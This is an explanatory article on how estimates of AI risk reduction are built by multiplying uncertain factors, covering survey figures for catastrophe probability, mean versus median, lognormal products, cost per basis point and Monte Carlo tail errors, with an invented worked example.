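# Multiplying uncertain factors in estimates of AI risk reduction

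## How a risk-reduction estimate is built by multiplication

An estimate of AI risk reduction puts a number on how much a piece of work, such as a research programme or a single career, lowers the probability of a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence. Donors and grantmakers use these numbers to compare projects with each other and with charities outside AI. The estimator usually splits the effect into several uncertain factors, guesses a value for each and multiplies the guesses together. A typical estimate multiplies the probability of the catastrophe by the fraction of that risk the work could remove and by the chance that the work succeeds.

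### Why estimators split the effect into factors

A medical trial compares people who received a treatment with people who did not. No such trial can test whether an intervention prevents a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, because there is only one world to observe, and an averted catastrophe looks the same as one that was never going to happen. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reviewed the available methods for SoGive, an organisation that evaluates grants, and classed randomised trials as impossible for this reason. Trials of intermediate outcomes, such as whether lobbying leads to new laws, are more feasible, but most projects in the field offer too few cases. Fellowships are a partial exception, because an evaluator can pool several cohorts or compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed.

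For most projects, estimating risk reduction means reasoning along the pathway to impact, multiplying the chances of success at each step by the size of the effect if every step succeeds. Evidence may help estimate one factor even if it doesn't help estimate the whole, and two people who disagree about the answer can find out which factor they disagree on. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied a related idea to the risk itself. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three forecasters with strong track records, and drew out 75 smaller forecasting questions whose answers would change the interviewees' views of the overall risk.

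The drawback is that the inputs are mostly judgement. NunoSempere warns that estimators who work this way have left normal scientific practice, may not convince anyone else, and may end up distrusting their own results. In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Trazzi (2025), a donor, asked for statements of the form "$10 million to this organisation would reduce extinction risk from AI by 0.01–0.1%". (GiveWell is a charity evaluator that ranks mostly global health programmes by cost-effectiveness.) Michael Dickens raised the same doubt in reply, saying that anyone could produce rough versions, but only by making up numbers for highly uncertain inputs. Readers would dispute those inputs, and changing them would radically change the results. Dickens still thought people should make more of these estimates. In the same thread, Neel Nanda thought this could work only if each estimate stated the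 worldview behind it, as in "given these assumptions, an extra million dollars has this effect".

An example from 2026 shows what the factors look like in practice. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, a first-year university student choosing a career, tried to work out what one more early-career safety researcher is worth, measured in donations to GiveWell's charities. The main inputs, with their default values, were:

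- the probability of an AI catastrophe (0.75%);
- the relative fall in that risk each time the field's cumulative research effort doubles (5%);
- the newcomer's output before the arrival of human-level AI ends the career, as a part of the field's total (about 1.7 researcher-years, adjusted for quality, out of roughly 15,000);
- the share of that work which nobody else would have done (30%);
- the number of people at stake, counting future generations (about 90 billion, weighted by probability);
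- the cost of saving a life by donating instead ($4,000, before an adjustment for the chance that AI makes the donation redundant).

Some of these numbers are much better supported than others. The output figure draws on a study of how productivity varies among Norwegian academics, while the 30% is a judgement call. For the 5%, Hazem took the approach from comments on an earlier forum post, says that nobody has measured the quantity, and calls it the input that inspires the least confidence.

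The first input was a mistake. Hazem had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but one of its members wrote in to say that the group's published figure was 25%, about 33 times higher. Because the estimate multiplies its inputs, correcting this one and holding the others fixed also raises the risk reduction credited to the career about 33-fold.

### The probability of catastrophe and the reduction a project causes

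Published values for the first factor differ by more than any correction of that kind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. One question asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), half of the 1,321 people who answered it said 5% or less, the average was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, but Kauk thinks they probably reflect what people have published, so they add little independent evidence.

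More recent surveys define the outcome more precisely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that an AI catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a project that uses AI systems as forecasters. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The most extreme estimates come from individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy).

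Estimates of AI risk differ partly because experts disagree and partly because they define the risk differently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 areas of AI risk each carry at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), so the result is less alarming than it first seems beside an estimate of 10% by 2100. Anyone who takes a probability from a survey therefore has to use the same definition and deadline for the other factors in the multiplication. Even then, the probability remains uncertain. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really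 knows how to give a sensible estimate".

However high this probability is, it does not measure what a project achieves. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, makes the point with a story. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven or everyone to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, which is as serious as anyone could ask, but the chance that handing over the wallet changes the outcome is minute, and only the second number bears on whether to pay. (A Pascal's mugging is a situation in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff seems to oblige someone to give in to an absurd demand.)

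Thornley thinks an individual's chance of making the difference is high enough that safety work is not futile, since most people are only a few introductions away from a president or the head of an AI company. One commenter added that many actions with tiny effects can together change the risk a lot, so it would be a mistake for everyone to decline to act because each contribution is small. Both arguments are about how much the work reduces the risk, and a high probability of catastrophe doesn't settle either of them.

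The reduction can be absolute or relative. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 5%. An absolute reduction of one percentage point lowers it to 4%, while a relative reduction of 1% removes a hundredth of the risk and lowers it to 4.95%. In everyday language, "cuts the risk by 1%" could mean either, though in this example the absolute reduction is 20 times as large.

An estimate depends on whether a percentage reduction in risk is absolute or relative. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction "by 0.1%", the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is correct if the reduction is absolute (0.1 percentage points), since 0.1% of roughly 8.3 billion people is 8.3 million. If it is relative and the initial risk is 5%, the expected number is about 415,000.

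A second, less obvious case is *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, a 2026 forum post. It multiplies 500 billion expected years of human life by a 50% chance that the field succeeds and by "a 5% reduction in risk", then divides the result among 2,500 researchers, which gives each of them five million years. The calculation includes no factor for the probability of catastrophe. This works if 5% means five percentage points, or if catastrophe is otherwise certain. If it means cutting a 5% risk by a twentieth, each researcher's share falls to 250,000 years.

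Single projects reduce absolute risk by such small amounts that percentages are awkward, so funders often use basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or 0.0001. Funders can compare projects by dividing each project's cost by the number of basis points of risk it removes.

### A running example

From here on, the example is an invented research programme with invented numbers. It costs $10 million and works on one technical problem in AI safety. The programme reduces the probability of catastrophe by p × f × w × c, where the four factors are as follows.

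| Factor | Meaning | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Probability of an AI catastrophe | 5% | 1% to 25% |
| f | Share of that risk removed if the programme's problem is solved | 10% | 2% to 50% |
| w | The programme's addition to the chance of solving it | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% |
| c | Share of that contribution that would not have happened anyway | 30% | 10% to 90% |

Solving the problem would remove a tenth of the 5% risk, or half a percentage point. The programme raises the chance of a solution by one in a thousand (from 20%, say, to 20.1%), so its expected effect is a thousandth of that half point, or 5 in a million. But other people would probably have done much of the same work a little later with other money, so only 30% of that effect is due to the programme, or 1.5 in a million.

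That is an absolute reduction of 0.00015 percentage points, or 0.015 basis points, at a cost of about $670 million per basis point. The relative reduction leaves out p, so it is f × w × c, or 0.003% of the risk, whatever the size of that risk.

Each value in the median column is a *point estimate*, a single number used for a quantity the estimator does not know. A *distribution* gives more information by assigning a probability to every value the factor might have. The intervals in the last column summarise such distributions. A 90% interval leaves a 5% chance that the true value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. Because p is itself a probability, its interval shows one estimator's uncertainty about which figure a much better informed judge would settle on. The 0% to 70% range in the researchers' survey instead shows how much people disagree with each other.

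The intervals look lopsided because they are symmetric in ratios. The range for p runs from a fifth of its median to five times its median. The range for w runs from a tenth of its median to ten times its median, so it spans two *orders of magnitude* (factors of ten). Ranges like this suit quantities where an estimate might be several times too high or too low, and where subtracting a fixed margin would soon produce impossible negative values.

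The *median* is the value that the true quantity is equally likely to be above or below. The *mean*, or expected value, is the average of all possible values, each weighted by its probability. The two can differ widely. For example, if w had only three possible values, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, all equally likely, its median would be 0.1% and its mean 0.37%. In the survey of AI researchers, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high answers.

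Multiplying four distributions generally takes a computer, and the usual method is *Monte Carlo simulation*. The program draws a random value for each factor, choosing more likely values more often, and multiplies the four draws. One round might produce a p of 12%, an f of 4%, a w of 0.3% and a c of 60%, for a reduction of 8.6 in a million. Another might produce 2%, 20%, 0.03% and 25%, for 0.3 in a million. After many thousands of rounds, the average of the results approximates the mean of the product, the middle result approximates its median, and cutting off the lowest and highest 5% leaves a 90% interval.

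Whether the extra work matters depends on how close the decision is. A risk reduction of 1.5 in a million, multiplied by 8.3 billion people, comes to about 12,000 expected lives saved, or roughly $800 each, counting only people alive today. GiveWell's top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500, according to figures Hazem cites, so the invented programme looks like the better buy. If its true effect were ten times smaller, the cost per life would be about $8,000 and the ranking would reverse. The interval for w alone is wide enough to allow an effect ten times smaller or ten times larger. The calculation that gave 1.5 in a million used one number from each row of the table and none of the intervals.

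## What happens to averages and ranges when uncertain factors are multiplied

All four of those numbers were medians. A funder who wants to know how much risk reduction to expect on average from $10 million needs the mean, which for this programme is almost nine times the figure calculated from the medians.

### The mean of a product

Suppose p is either 2% or 8% and f is either 5% or 15%, with each value equally likely. Suppose also that the two factors are independent, so learning one doesn't change the estimate of the other. The four possible products are 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.4% and 1.2%, which average 0.5%. Multiplying the mean of p (5%) by the mean of f (10%) also gives 0.5%.

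The match holds in general. Hold f at some value and average over p, and the result is f times the mean of p. Then average over f, and the result is the mean of f times the mean of p. Independence matters in the first step, because p must have the same average whatever value f takes. Each further factor repeats the argument. For independent factors, then, the mean of the product equals the product of the means, however wide or lopsided the distributions are. (When factors are correlated the rule fails.)

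An estimator who wants only the mean can therefore multiply point estimates and skip the simulation, provided that each point estimate is itself a mean. This partly answers the well-known complaint in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) that point estimates "implicitly claim complete certainty about all the parameters". The paper is about the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. It illustrates the problem with an invented case in which nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the natural point estimate of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion, or 100 stars with intelligent life in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. Both figures are correct averages, because 0.1 is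 the mean of every factor, but the point estimates hide the spread around the average, including the chance that the true product is far smaller.

The same rule doesn't always hold for medians. In the nine-factor case, each factor's median is also 0.1, but the median of the product is about 0.09 in a billion, roughly one-eleventh of the product of the medians. The two are equal when each factor's logarithm is symmetric around its median. This holds for the factors in the running example because their intervals are symmetric in ratios, so 1.5 in a million is the true median of the programme's effect.

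The product of the medians is usually too low as an estimate of the mean. Most factors in a risk-reduction estimate are small fractions with a lot of room above them and very little below, so their distributions have a long right tail, which pulls the mean above the median. Multiplying the factors compounds the shortfall. If each of four means is one and a half times its median, the product of the medians is about a fifth of the product of the means. The median can also overstate the mean when the long tail is on the low side, as when an estimator thinks a step is 95% likely to succeed but might be only 50% likely.

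The choice of average can matter even before any multiplication. If an estimator takes p from the survey of AI researchers, using the mean answer instead of the median roughly triples the resulting estimate.

### Why products tend towards a lognormal shape

Multiplying uncertain factors produces a skewed result even when the factors themselves are not skewed. In *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide for pharmacologists, Motulsky, Head and Clarke (2025) simulated 1,000 throws of four dice. The sums of the four dice had a symmetrical distribution, while the products clustered at the low end with a long tail to the right. (The mean product is 3.5 to the fourth power, about 150, and the possible range is 1 to 1,296.) They explain the effect with a value of 10 that randomly doubles to 20 or halves to 5. The gain is 10 and the loss only 5, although the ratio is the same in both directions.

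Multiplying more uncertain factors widens the gap between the average and the typical result. Clark University's *Random multiplicative processes*, a physics exercise, gives formulas for both. With 20 independent factors, each equally likely to be 2 or ½, the mean of the product is 1.25^20, or about 87, but the most probable value is 1, because ten doublings and ten halvings cancel out.

Logarithms make the resulting shape predictable, because they turn multiplication into addition:

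ln(p × f × w × c) = ln p + ln f + ln w + ln c

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities approaches a bell curve, almost regardless of the shape of each quantity's distribution, as long as a few of them don't dominate. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, so with many independent factors it should approach a bell curve too. A positive quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve has a *lognormal distribution*. *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus* (2025) proves a version of this result for independent factors that share one distribution, and connects it to Gibrat's law of proportionate effect, under which each new value of a quantity is the previous value times an independent random factor. Simple arguments like this explain many of the lognormal distributions in nature and society.

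Astronomers applied the theorem to a product of uncertain factors well before anyone did so for AI risk. In *The Statistical Drake Equation*, Maccone (2008) replaced each of the equation's seven numbers with a random variable. The number of stars in the galaxy, for instance, became 300 billion with a standard deviation of 100 billion. He took logarithms, applied the central limit theorem, and concluded that the number of civilisations is lognormal. When he made all seven factors uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere in their range, the mean of the lognormal was "of the same order" as the classical answer. If the factors are independent, the true mean equals the classical answer exactly, because Maccone set each factor's mean to the old point estimate and the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. Any gap comes from treating the product of seven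 uniform factors as lognormal.

The Drake equation's seven factors are few for the theorem, which Maccone states in *SETI and Darwinian Evolution Merged Mathematically* for a sum whose number of terms grows without limit. *Astrobiology*, a later paper by other researchers, splits the equation into 49 factors, partly because Maccone's method becomes more reliable as factors are added. More factors do make the theorem's approximation better, but it's hard to see how the estimate benefits much. Splitting one poorly understood quantity into seven doesn't make the pieces independent, and someone still has to guess each of them.

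The lognormal approximation can also fail when one factor dominates, because the product then takes on that factor's shape, or when the factors have upper limits. Frisch and Sornette (1997), in *Extreme deviations and applications*, considered a rock that breaks repeatedly. Each fragment is some fraction of the piece it came from, so every factor is at most 1, as in a chain of probabilities. They point out that the sizes after many breaks don't in general follow a lognormal distribution, except very close to the peak. *Multifractality of Drop Breakup in Air-blast Nozzle Atomization Process*, a study of liquid sprays, similarly warns that the central limit theorem describes the middle of the distribution and cannot be applied to rare events, although rare events contribute most to averages of high powers of the quantity.

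A lognormal approximation can badly overstate the mean of a product. For the nine uniform factors above, the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of 3. A lognormal distribution with the same centre and spread on the logarithmic scale has a mean of 5.7 in a billion, but the true mean is 1 in a billion. Its median is much closer, at 0.06 in a billion compared with the true 0.09. The approximation overstates the mean because it gives too much probability to high values, including some above the largest product that nine factors of at most 0.2 can make. When factors are bounded, it is safer to calculate the mean with the product-of-means rule and use the lognormal only for a rough range.

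### The lognormal formulas and the running example

The *log-spread*, written σ, is the standard deviation of a quantity's natural logarithm, and it measures how many times too high or too low an estimate may be. A lognormal distribution is fixed by its median and its log-spread, and everything else follows from those:

- mean = median × exp(σ²/2), the form in which Gibert (2024), in *Information theory, Signal Analysis and Inverse Problem*, gives it;
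- 90% interval = median divided by exp(1.645σ) to median multiplied by exp(1.645σ).

The 1.645 comes from the bell curve, which has 90% of its area within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre. Estimators usually start with the 90% interval and calculate the log-spread from it. If the interval runs from the median divided by k to the median times k, the log-spread is ln(k)/1.645. For p, k is 5, so it is ln(5)/1.645, or about 0.98.

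The product of independent lognormal factors is exactly lognormal, without relying on the central limit theorem. Its median is the product of the factors' medians. Its squared log-spread is the sum of their squared log-spreads, a rule given in *A Method to Dynamic Stochastic Multicriteria Decision Making*. The results below assume that all four factors in the running example are lognormal and independent.

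| Factor | Median | Interval, times either side | Log-spread σ | σ² | Mean ÷ median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 5% | 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 8.1% |
| f | 10% | 5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 16% |
| w | 0.1% | 10 | 1.40 | 1.96 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| c | 30% | 3 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 1.25 | 37% |
| Product | 1.5 in a million | 31 | 2.08 | 4.32 | 8.7 | 13 in a million |

Multiplying the four means in the last column gives an overall mean of 13 in a million. Multiplying the median of 1.5 in a million by exp(2.08²/2), or 8.7, gives the same result. Across 8.3 billion people, using the mean instead of the median raises the estimate from 12,000 lives saved to about 108,000. Much of that higher figure comes from a small share of outcomes in which several factors are all high.

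The 90% interval runs from about 0.05 to 46 in a million, or 31 times either side of the median. Multiplying the four low ends together and the four high ends together gives a much wider range, from 0.002 to 1,125 in a million, or 750 times either side. This range is too wide because it assumes that all four factors sit at the same extreme at once. The chance that four independent factors all fall in their lowest 5% is one in 160,000. On a logarithmic scale, the combined spread of independent factors is the square root of the sum of their squared spreads, which is smaller than the sum of the spreads. The wider range would contain the true value about 99.9% of the time, so calling it a 90% interval greatly overstates the uncertainty implied by the inputs.

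For the same reason, the widest factor accounts for a disproportionate part of the total. Here that factor is w, which contributes 1.96 of the 4.32, or 45%. Learning that w was exactly 0.1% would shrink the interval for the product from 31 times either side to about 13, while learning that c was exactly 30% would shrink it only to 25. Work on improving this estimate would therefore help most if it focused on w.

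If the medians stay fixed, the formula for the mean gives a larger expected benefit as uncertainty grows. Suppose the estimator becomes less sure about w and widens its interval from a factor of 10 either side of the median to a factor of 30. The programme's mean triples, from 13 to about 41 in a million, even though there is no new evidence that the programme is better. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the estimator keeping the median fixed while widening the range, and people may not think about their guesses that way.

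Maccone used the opposite convention, keeping each factor's mean at the old point estimate and putting the uncertainty around it. This leaves the mean of the product unchanged and lowers the median. If the four point estimates in the running example were means, the programme's expected effect would be 1.5 in a million and its median effect about 0.17 in a million. "My best guess is 5%" could refer to a mean or a median, and the two readings change the final answer by a factor of 8.7. It seems worth asking anyone who supplies a number which one they meant. A stated 90% interval also helps, since most people find it easier to say what would surprise them than to give the mean of a skewed distribution.

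### Three costs per basis point

Funders usually want a cost per basis point, and calculating one from an uncertain reduction adds another source of confusion. The programme's cost is fixed at $10 million, so only the reduction is uncertain. Dividing $10 million by the median reduction of 0.015 basis points gives $670 million per basis point, as before. Dividing by the mean reduction of 0.13 basis points gives $77 million. Calculating a cost per basis point in every round of the simulation and then averaging those costs gives $5.8 billion.

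The three calculations use the same inputs, but the highest cost is 75 times the lowest. *1/E(X) is not E(1/X)* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, derives the size of this gap. The average of 1/X is never smaller than 1 divided by the average of X, and the two are equal only if X is constant. If X is lognormal, so is 1/X, because taking the reciprocal reverses the sign of the logarithm without changing its spread. The average cost is therefore the median cost multiplied by exp(σ²/2), while the cost at the mean reduction is the median cost divided by the same factor. The ratio between the two is exp(σ²), which is 75 when σ is 2.08.

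*Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading*, another forum post, gives a simpler example. An intervention costs $10,000 and saves 1, 100 or 199 lives, each with a probability of one third. On average it saves 100 lives, at $100 each. But dividing cost by lives saved in Guesstimate, a tool for Monte Carlo simulation, gives a mean of about $3,400 per life. The mean is so high because the outcome with one life saved costs $10,000 per life, far more than the other two.

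A funder who wants to reduce risk as much as possible on average should use the figure of $77 million per basis point. Suppose the alternative is a project that is certain to deliver one basis point for every $100 million. Spending $10 million on that project buys 0.1 basis points, while the running example's programme delivers 0.13 on average for the same money, so the programme is the better choice. A funder who used the $5.8 billion figure would choose the certain project even if it cost $1 billion per basis point, when $10 million would buy only 0.01 basis points.

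The averaged cost is so high because of the rounds in which the programme achieves almost nothing. At the low end of the 90% interval, the cost is about $20 billion per basis point, even though the funder spends only $10 million, as in every other round. If there were also a 10% chance that the programme had no effect, its mean reduction would fall by a tenth and the cost at the mean would rise to $85 million, which seems a reasonable change, but the averaged cost would become infinite.

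Commenters on the post disagreed about some of this. One distinguished between chance and ignorance. If the intervention's result varies from run to run, funding it many times brings the overall cost close to $100 per life. If it always saves the same number of lives, whether 1, 100 or 199, and the donor doesn't know which, repetition averages nothing out, and this commenter thought the expected cost would stay near $3,400. The commenter is right about repetition, and the point applies to much AI safety work, where the doubt is about whether an approach works at all. But a donor still expects to save 100 lives for $10,000 in either case, and ignorance only makes the total less predictable. Another commenter argued that dividing by the mean ignores the risk of spending a lot and achieving little. That is a reasonable worry for a risk-averse funder, but averaging the cost per life is an odd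 way to express it, because any chance of saving no one would make the average infinite and rule out the project.

When the cost is uncertain too, the right average depends on how the donor commits the money. The post originally recommended dividing the mean cost by the mean effect, but its author revised this after commenters objected. Imagine an intervention that saves exactly one life and costs $10, $1,000 or $1,990, with equal probability. A donor who promises to fund it whatever it costs will pay $1,000 on average for one life. A donor who gives a fixed $6,000 to an intervention that can be repeated will save 600 lives, 6 or about 3, an average of 203, or roughly $30 per life. The second donor should therefore average lives per dollar. Health economists have generally considered the first situation. *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) compares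 the mean of the ratios with the ratio of the means and concludes that the ratio of the means follows from the theory of cost-effectiveness analysis. In the running example the cost is fixed at $10 million, so both methods give $77 million per basis point.

One way to avoid trouble with ratios is to use net benefits instead. *Net Health Benefits* proposes this for medical studies, arguing that confidence intervals for cost-effectiveness ratios have theoretical limitations that make them inappropriate in many situations. A net benefit is the effect of a treatment minus the effect that the same money would have bought at some threshold price. With a threshold of $100 million per basis point, $10 million has to buy 0.1 basis points to break even, so the running example has a mean net benefit of 0.03 basis points. Because the uncertain reduction is no longer in a denominator, its mean is enough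 to calculate the mean net benefit.

Health economists also report the probability that a project beats the threshold, which one commenter on the forum post recommended. In the running example, the programme clears a $100 million threshold on average, but the probability that its true effect does is about 18%. A funder with many such grants can accept that, but someone who has to defend a single grant to a board may find it harder.

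### Factors that cannot exceed 1

A lognormal distribution has no upper limit, but all four factors in the running example are probabilities or shares, which cannot exceed 100%. In a simulation, about 3.6% of the draws for c would be above 1, along with 0.9% for f and 0.1% for p. A draw of c = 1.4, for example, would credit the programme with 140% of its own contribution.

The simplest fix is a cap, which replaces any draw above 1 with 1. Capping each factor lowers the programme's mean by about 6%, from 13.0 to 12.2 in a million. Nearly all of that drop comes from f and c, because the medians of p and w are too far below 1 for the cap to matter much. Discarding draws above 1 and drawing again lowers the mean more, by about 18%, because each discarded draw is usually replaced by a much smaller one. Both corrections are small compared with the factor of 8.7 between the mean and the median.

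A *log-uniform distribution* spreads probability evenly across orders of magnitude between a lowest and a highest value, so a factor is as likely to lie between 0.01% and 0.1% as between 0.1% and 1%. It suits an estimator who is willing to set limits but has no view about where the factor lies between them. Log-uniform distributions with the same medians and 90% intervals as the running example give a mean of 12.6 in a million. This is close to the running example's mean, which suggests that the choice of shape has little effect here as long as the intervals match.

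For probabilities, the standard choice in health economics is the *beta distribution*, which runs from 0 to 1 and can be skewed in either direction. *The cost-effectiveness of tailored smoking cessation interventions* follows common recommendations to use beta distributions for probabilities, lognormal distributions for relative risks and gamma distributions, which are also right-skewed, for costs. In AI risk, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) chose beta distributions in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* because they are flexible and exclude impossible values. A beta is clearly better than a lognormal when a factor is probably large. For example, if an estimator thinks there is a 70% chance that AI companies would adopt a finished technique, but is quite uncertain about that figure, a lognormal would put a substantial part of its probability above 1.

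A beta distribution is less suitable for small factors that span orders of magnitude, particularly if the estimator fits it in the usual textbook way, by calculating its two parameters from a mean and a variance. *Cost-Effectiveness of Radiotherapy and Its Impact on Patient Quality of Life*, a Greek study, gives the formulas. When the standard deviation was too large for the mean, the formulas returned negative parameters, which a beta cannot have, and the researchers adjusted the standard deviations until the distribution was valid.

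The formulas give a result for w, but it is useless. A beta with the same mean and variance as the lognormal for w has a median of 0.014%, compared with 0.1% in the table. Its fifth percentile is near one in ten billion, about a million times lower than the estimator's stated 0.01%. The mean of the programme's effect would still be 13 in a million, so a reader who checked only the mean would miss the error. It is better to fit the distribution to the stated interval and then check its mean.

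## When a few extreme outcomes set the mean

A 90% interval leaves out the top 5% of outcomes, which supply 67% of the mean in the running example. In these outcomes, the programme reduces the risk by more than 46 in a million. The top 1%, which start at about 190 in a million, supply 40% of the mean, while the bottom half supplies 2%.

### How much of the mean comes from the tail

These shares follow from a short calculation. Write a lognormal quantity as m × exp(σZ), where m is the median and Z follows the standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An outcome's value of Z is its *standard score*, the number of log-spreads by which it lies above the median. Each outcome contributes to the mean in proportion to its size times its probability. The size grows as exp(σZ) and the probability is proportional to exp(−Z²/2), and the product of the two rearranges to

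exp(σZ) × exp(−Z²/2) = exp(σ²/2) × exp(−(Z − σ)²/2)

The last term is the same bell curve moved up by σ, and the term before it is a constant. The share of the mean that comes from outcomes with a standard score above z is therefore the part of the moved curve that lies above z:

share of the mean from outcomes above z = Φ(σ − z)

Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x. The best 5% of outcomes begin at z = 1.645, so with σ = 2.08 their share of the mean, Φ(σ − z), is Φ(0.43), or 67%. The best 1% begin at z = 2.326, so their share is Φ(−0.25), or 40%.

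The mean is exp(σ²/2) times the median, which puts it σ/2 standard deviations above the median on the log scale. The chance that the true value exceeds the mean is therefore Φ(−σ/2), or 15% in the running example. If a funder pays for the programme because its mean risk reduction is 13 in a million, there is about an 85% chance that the true reduction is smaller.

| Log-spread σ | 90% interval, times either side of the median | Chance of exceeding the mean | Share of the mean from the best 5% | Share from the best 1% |
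|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 31% | 26% | 9% |
| 2 | 27 | 16% | 64% | 37% |
| 2.08 (running example) | 31 | 15% | 67% | 40% |
| 3 | 139 | 7% | 91% | 75% |

A product can be extreme even if none of its factors are. In the running example, the most likely combination of values that just reaches the best 1% of outcomes is p at 15%, f at 29%, w at 0.9% and c at 49%. Each value lies inside its own 90% interval, so someone checking the factors one at a time for implausible values would find none.

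The same arithmetic applies in electronics. Romeo, Da Costa and Bardou, in *Broad distribution effects in sums of lognormal random variables*, plotted these shares and found a close match in simulations of current leaking through transistor gates. The insulating layer's thickness has a standard deviation of only 0.18 nanometres, but the current depends exponentially on that thickness. The current therefore has a log-spread of about 2.3, and a small part of the layer carries most of it.

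### Why simulations miss the tail

A simulation can find the mean only if it draws enough of these rare outcomes. The usual measure of its accuracy is the *standard error*, the standard deviation of the simulated mean from one run to the next. For n draws from a lognormal distribution, as a fraction of the true mean, it is

relative standard error = √((exp(σ²) − 1)/n)

According to its documentation page *Monte Carlo Simulations*, Guesstimate uses 5,000 draws, which is enough for most estimates. In the running example, 5,000 draws give a standard error of about 12%, which is tolerable. Adding three more factors as uncertain as w would raise the log-spread to 3.2 and the standard error to about 240%. Reducing the error to 5% would take about 30,000 draws for the running example and 11 million with the added factors.

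A typical run misses by less than the standard error of 240%. Most runs come out somewhat too low, and none can be more than 100% too low because every draw is positive. An occasional run that includes a huge draw comes out several times too high. With a log-spread of 3.2, outcomes rarer than one in 5,000 account for 37% of the mean, and more than a third of 5,000-draw runs contain none of them. Romeo and colleagues' rule of thumb is that this stops being a problem when the number of draws is much larger than exp(σ²) − 1, which is 74 for the running example and about 28,000 for a log-spread of 3.2.

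Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, had a more severe version of this problem with its cost-effectiveness tool. When the model allowed for a long future, the expected value of work on existential risk switched between positive and negative from run to run, even with 150,000 draws, and the estimate stabilised only after billions of draws.

When the factors are independent, the best remedy is to multiply their means instead of simulating, which gives the exact mean at any log-spread. More draws also help, but the number needed grows very quickly with σ. A third option is *importance sampling*, which *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023) explains as drawing from a distribution where the tail event happens more often, then weighting each result to cancel the bias.

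In the running example, the programmer could raise the medians to about 13% for p, 26% for f, 0.7% for w and 47% for c. A typical round would then give a reduction of 113 in a million. Such a round is about 8.7 times less likely under the original distributions, so it gets a weight of 0.115. Multiplying 113 by 0.115 gives 13 in a million, the true mean. With these medians and the original log-spreads, the weighted result is exactly the true mean in every round. This happens only because the example is purely lognormal, in which case a formula already gives the exact mean. Importance sampling is more useful when the factors have caps or when the formula adds as well as multiplies.

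According to *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025), however, the draws from a badly chosen sampling distribution may all have moderate weights, which makes the error estimate reassuring even though the answer is much too low. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that relying on the error estimate to judge whether the answer is accurate is unsound in general. One of their examples amounts to averaging draws of a positive, roughly lognormal quantity with a true mean of 1 and a log-spread of about 4.2. The estimated error stayed fairly small in runs of up to a million draws, although the average had not settled. The error is estimated from the same draws as the average, so it can't account for large values that the run has missed.

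Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check: calculate the share of the total that comes from the single largest draw, average that share over repeated runs, and trust the result only if the average is below a threshold such as 1%. With 5,000 draws, the largest draw in the running example typically supplies 4% or 5% of the total, so the example fails at the 1% threshold and would need about 100,000 draws to pass. With a log-spread of 3.2, the largest draw typically supplies about a sixth. The check isn't foolproof. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a case in which one very rare outcome supplies half of the mean and all the others are equal. Until a run hits the rare outcome, no draw stands out and the estimate passes the check. An AI risk estimate that includes a small chance of some transformative success could have this structure.

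It also helps to check how the mean changes when the product is capped at different values. Suppose nobody believes that a $10 million programme could remove more than 10 basis points of risk. Capping the product there lowers the running example's mean from 13 to 12 in a million, and capping it at one basis point lowers the mean to 8.4. The mean is therefore reasonably stable, although it depends on the tail. With the same median and a log-spread of 3.2, the mean would be about 250 in a million without a cap and about 52 with a cap of 10 basis points, so the estimate would mostly reflect where the estimator set the cap.

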